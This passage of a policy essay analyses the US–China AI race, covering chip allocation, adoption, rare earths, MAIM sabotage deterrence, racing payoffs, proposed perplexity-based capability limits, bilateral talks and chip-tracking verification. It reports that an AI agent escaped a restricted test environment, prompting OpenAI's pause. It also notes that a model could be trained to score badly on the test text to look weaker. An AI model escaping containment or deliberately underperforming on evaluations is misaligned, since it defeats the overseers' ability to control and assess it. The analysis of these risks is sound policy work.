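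The Chinese government's allocation of chips is better evidence of whether it is racing for AGI than its wording is. A state racing for AGI would probably put its scarce chips into one project, and Beijing has made no concerted move to do so. China is therefore probably not racing as a country, although some of its companies are. Beijing could change course quickly, and in the simple model that converts compute into months, a national project with two thirds of China's compute would trail the top American company by only three to five months.

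### Does adoption matter more than invention?

If China is right to concentrate on adoption, an American lead in models may bring less power than its supporters expect. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that when a technology has many uses, as electricity does, the country that adopts it most widely gains the most, even if others lead in the newest industries. Such technologies raise productivity only after thousands of businesses reorganise around them, which takes decades. Germany led in chemicals in the late nineteenth century, but the United States pulled ahead economically because it had more engineers who could put machinery to work across its industries.

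Faster adoption can outweigh a head start. Suppose the United States reaches AGI six months before China and then adopts it in another 10% of its economy each year, while China manages 20%. China would catch up one year after the American breakthrough, when both countries would be at 10%. A year later, China would be at 30% and the United States at 20%.

Froman reports in *China, the United States, and the AI Race* that China installed about 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, more than the rest of the world combined, while American factories installed 34,000. But most industrial robots don't need advanced AI, so these figures mainly show China's strength in manufacturing. Ding argued in 2023 that China was worse at spreading new technologies than at inventing them.

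AGI may also break the historical pattern. Ding attributes slow adoption largely to the need for many skilled people, but AGI could supply that skill itself. It might also settle the contest before adoption mattered. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) explains that the case for racing usually assumes AGI brings a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning enough power to dominate the world.

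Froman asks what the winner could do with a six-month lead. At the ordinary pace of progress, it could probably do little that would last, because armies and factories take longer than that to re-equip. If those six months brought several years' worth of progress, the winner might be able to do much more. Ding's argument is therefore strongest for today's AI and weakest for a fast intelligence explosion.

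### Rare earths and Taiwan

China dominates the refining of several materials used in chips, magnets and sensors, including gallium, germanium and heavy rare earths. In October 2025, it announced controls on products made anywhere in the world that contained at least 0.1% Chinese heavy rare earths. The rules resembled American controls on foreign goods made with American technology.

A cut-off of Chinese minerals would slow the production of new chips and chipmaking tools, but the chips already in American data centres would keep working. A cut-off is mainly useful to China as a bargaining tool. Within weeks of announcing its new rules, China reached a trade truce with the United States. China suspended the rules for a year, and in return the United States suspended an export control that would have extended its trade blacklist to companies owned by blacklisted firms. Trump and Xi agreed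 in November 2026 to maintain the truce, which was due to expire in January, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

A war over Taiwan would do far more damage, since it would probably stop most production of advanced chips. Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to become a war. But a war would not help China overtake the United States in AI any time soon. The five largest American owners of compute have about five times as much as China can use. At Huawei's 2026 rate of production, China would need more than 12 years to match what those five already have.

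A halt in chip production could lengthen the lead, measured in months, because everyone would progress more slowly. In the simple model, a fivefold advantage is a lead of about eight months while the leader's compute grows fourfold a year. If nobody's compute grew and methods kept improving threefold a year, China would need about 18 months to close the gap (ln 5 / ln 3 ≈ 1.5 years). China would therefore have little reason to start a war to catch up. It would have more reason to start one if it believed the United States was about to gain a permanent advantage.

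### Sabotage as a deterrent

A less drastic way to stop a leader is to sabotage its AI projects. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) with Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They argue that the threat of sabotage could keep the peace, much as the threat of nuclear retaliation did in the Cold War. They call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", or MAIM.

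If one country seemed close to using superintelligence to dominate the others, its rivals would try to stop it. They would start with spying and covert interference in training runs. If that failed, they could move on to open cyberattacks on data centres and power supplies, and finally to physical strikes. Since every country would expect this response, it should deter them all from trying to dominate. Hendrycks and his co-authors think the great powers are already in roughly this position. To make it more stable, they recommend that governments make clear which actions would provoke which response, and that companies build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.

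A rival would first struggle to know when to act. Radar can detect a missile launch, but a company can improve its AI in private for months, and there is no agreed definition of superintelligence. A rival that waited for certainty might act too late, but acting on suspicion could start a war over a threat that didn't exist.

Sabotage might also fail. Attackers can destroy a building full of chips, but the developer may have copies of the model elsewhere, and its researchers would still know how to make another. A delay of a few months might be enough for a close rival to catch up, but the rival would have to repeat the attack to stop the project for good.

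Critics also doubt that the threat is credible. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China attacking a nuclear-armed rival over research that looks harmless. But they say either country might take the risk if it could see an intelligence explosion under way, as the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis.

MAIM also conflicts with the plan to build a large, secure lead. American companies want to keep Chinese spies out of their systems, but good security would also make it harder for rivals to see what those companies were doing and to interfere. If MAIM works, the United States can stay ahead only until China feels seriously threatened. If it doesn't, a larger lead is safer to hold, but a country afraid of being left behind might be more tempted to act early.

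### The case against racing

Opponents of a race for AGI think that even the winner would probably regret it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum represent the usual case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither raced. The third column of the table gives their payoffs, in which only the order matters. The last column is a hypothetical variation that adds a disaster worth −10 to each country, with a 20% chance of happening if one races and 30% if both do.

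| United States | China | US payoff without disaster risk | US payoff with disaster risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Races | Holds back | 4 | 1.2 |
| Holds back | Holds back | 3 | 3 |
| Races | Races | 2 | −1.6 |
| Holds back | Races | 0 | −2 |

If racing carried no risk of disaster, each country would do better to race whatever the other did. With the risk, the United States does better to hold back if China does (3 versus 1.2) and to race if China races (−1.6 versus −2), and the same is true for China. Each country's best choice then depends on what it expects the other to do, so trust and inspections become much more valuable. With these payoffs, a disaster risk of just over 7% when one country races alone would be enough to make mutual restraint stable.

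The disagreement is therefore largely about the size of the risk. Rendall and colleagues expect a race to divert time and money from safety research and to reward whichever developer takes the fewest precautions. They cite a 2023 survey in which 40% of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. A race could also encourage governments to automate decisions about nuclear weapons or to attack a rival before it pulled ahead.

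Some opponents also think the lead would not last. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, argues that giving up safety rules for speed makes no sense when competitors catch up within months. As evidence, he writes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months. Such percentages are weak evidence of how long a lead lasts, and Chinese models were still most likely five to eight months behind in December 2026. But even that is a short lead to gain by giving up safeguards permanently.

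This argument applies more to deregulation than to export controls. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that a racing country prioritizes slowing its rivals as well as avoiding anything that slows its own developers. A government could keep chips from China while regulating its own companies strictly, which is close to what Amodei wants. This would reduce the pressure to cut corners, though China might still see it as hostile and respond by racing.

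Supporters of a lead reply that safety is one of the best reasons to have one, because a country that is far ahead has time to stop and fix problems. They also argue that safety researchers need powerful models to study and help with their work, so slowing AI would slow safety research too. Rendall and colleagues answer that this plan would work only if China did not attack while the United States pulled ahead, and if Washington chose to use the extra time on safety. They see little sign of concern for safety in the Trump administration.

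One recent case gives the supporters some evidence. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 after an AI agent escaped from a restricted test environment (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). A leading company can therefore stop voluntarily, at least for a while. But OpenAI said the pause had "a real competitive cost", and because its closest competitors are American, a larger lead over China would not remove that cost.

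### Would the leading companies slow down?

The heads of the leading companies have begun to ask for limits. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Altman and Amodei agreed in September 2026 that AI development needed to slow down. On 30 November, Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree to limit how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. The limits would loosen as safety methods improved, and a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. They wrote that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than give up human control.

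They suggested measuring progress by perplexity, which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had put forward a week earlier, as reported by Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = e^(−average of ln *p*)

Here, *p* is the probability the model gave to each word that came next. A model that always gave the right word a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4. With a probability of one half, its perplexity would be 2, and perfect prediction would give 1. A lower perplexity means a better model, as long as the models are compared on the same text.

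Perplexity has weaknesses as a basis for limits. It doesn't directly measure whether a model can finish a long task. A company could also make its model look weaker by training it to predict the test text badly. And a limit on perplexity could push companies towards more reinforcement learning. DeepSeek raised R1-Zero's score on a hard maths exam about fivefold by rewarding correct answers rather than better prediction of text. A company at the limit could make its models much more capable in the same way.

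The proposal also leaves the hardest decisions open. Constantin notes that it doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

A limit on AI capability would affect American companies first because they are ahead. If only they observed it, Chinese labs could reach the same level within months and then pass it. If Chinese labs observed it too, they would eventually catch up at the limit, erasing the American lead in model quality. The United States would still have more chips and could run more copies of its models. Under an agreed limit, Americans would therefore give up part of their lead in return for more safety, while China would give up much less at first.

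### What have Washington and Beijing agreed?

No agreement between companies would last long without the involvement of the US and Chinese governments. Trump and Xi met at the White House in September 2026 and agreed to start a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Despite the name, the talks are about AI in general. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the two leaders decided to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".

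The governments also agreed to alert each other directly to serious AI incidents. Before the leaders met again in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the governments to share methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). After the meeting on 19 November, he said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). BigGo Finance also reports an agreement to set up "minimum guardrails" for AI safety.

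These steps could prevent a misunderstanding or an accident from becoming a crisis, but none of them limits how capable AI may become. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. In Shenzhen, he opposed global AI rules while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Xi's position is easier for him to take, since the country that is behind loses less from a slowdown.

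The new American rule on remote access to chips took effect on the day of the meeting. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) cites analysts who expect the latest chip curbs to strain relations. The two leaders will probably meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### How could each side check the other?

A limit on AI would need inspections, because either country could gain a lot by cheating. The most detailed plan, in Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), is to track chips instead of searching for secret data centres, since only a few companies can make advanced chips.

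Inspectors would first count the chips in each declared data centre and install cameras to make sure none were removed. Future chips could also report their own location by measuring how long signals take to reach servers around the world, but engineers would have to make the chips hard to tamper with.

Inspectors would then need to know what the chips were being used for. A data centre could record its work, and inspectors could rerun a sample of that work to see whether the results matched. Both governments would have to trust the computers used for this check not to leak secrets. A simpler option is to limit the connections between groups of chips. For example, 128 chips could exchange data quickly with one another but only slowly with anything outside the group. They could still run models that answer users' questions, which needs little outside traffic, but couldn't be combined efficiently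 with thousands of other chips for a large training run.

Governments could start physical inspections immediately. Scher and Thiergart think most of the other methods would need years of research, although one kind of secure add-on for existing chips might be ready to install in under two years. If AGI arrives by 2030, work on these methods would have to start soon for governments to use them in an agreement.

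Better training methods would also weaken any limit on compute. If they keep cutting the compute needed for a given result to a third each year, the limit would have to fall at the same rate to keep capability from rising. After three years, it would be 1/27 of the original, and inspectors would have to monitor many more small data centres.

Export controls help verification by keeping most chips in a few countries, which reduces the number of governments that have to take part. But they also hinder it by encouraging smuggling. Epoch AI's upper estimate of the smuggled compute in China is more than five times its lower estimate, so inspectors could not be confident that China had declared all its chips.
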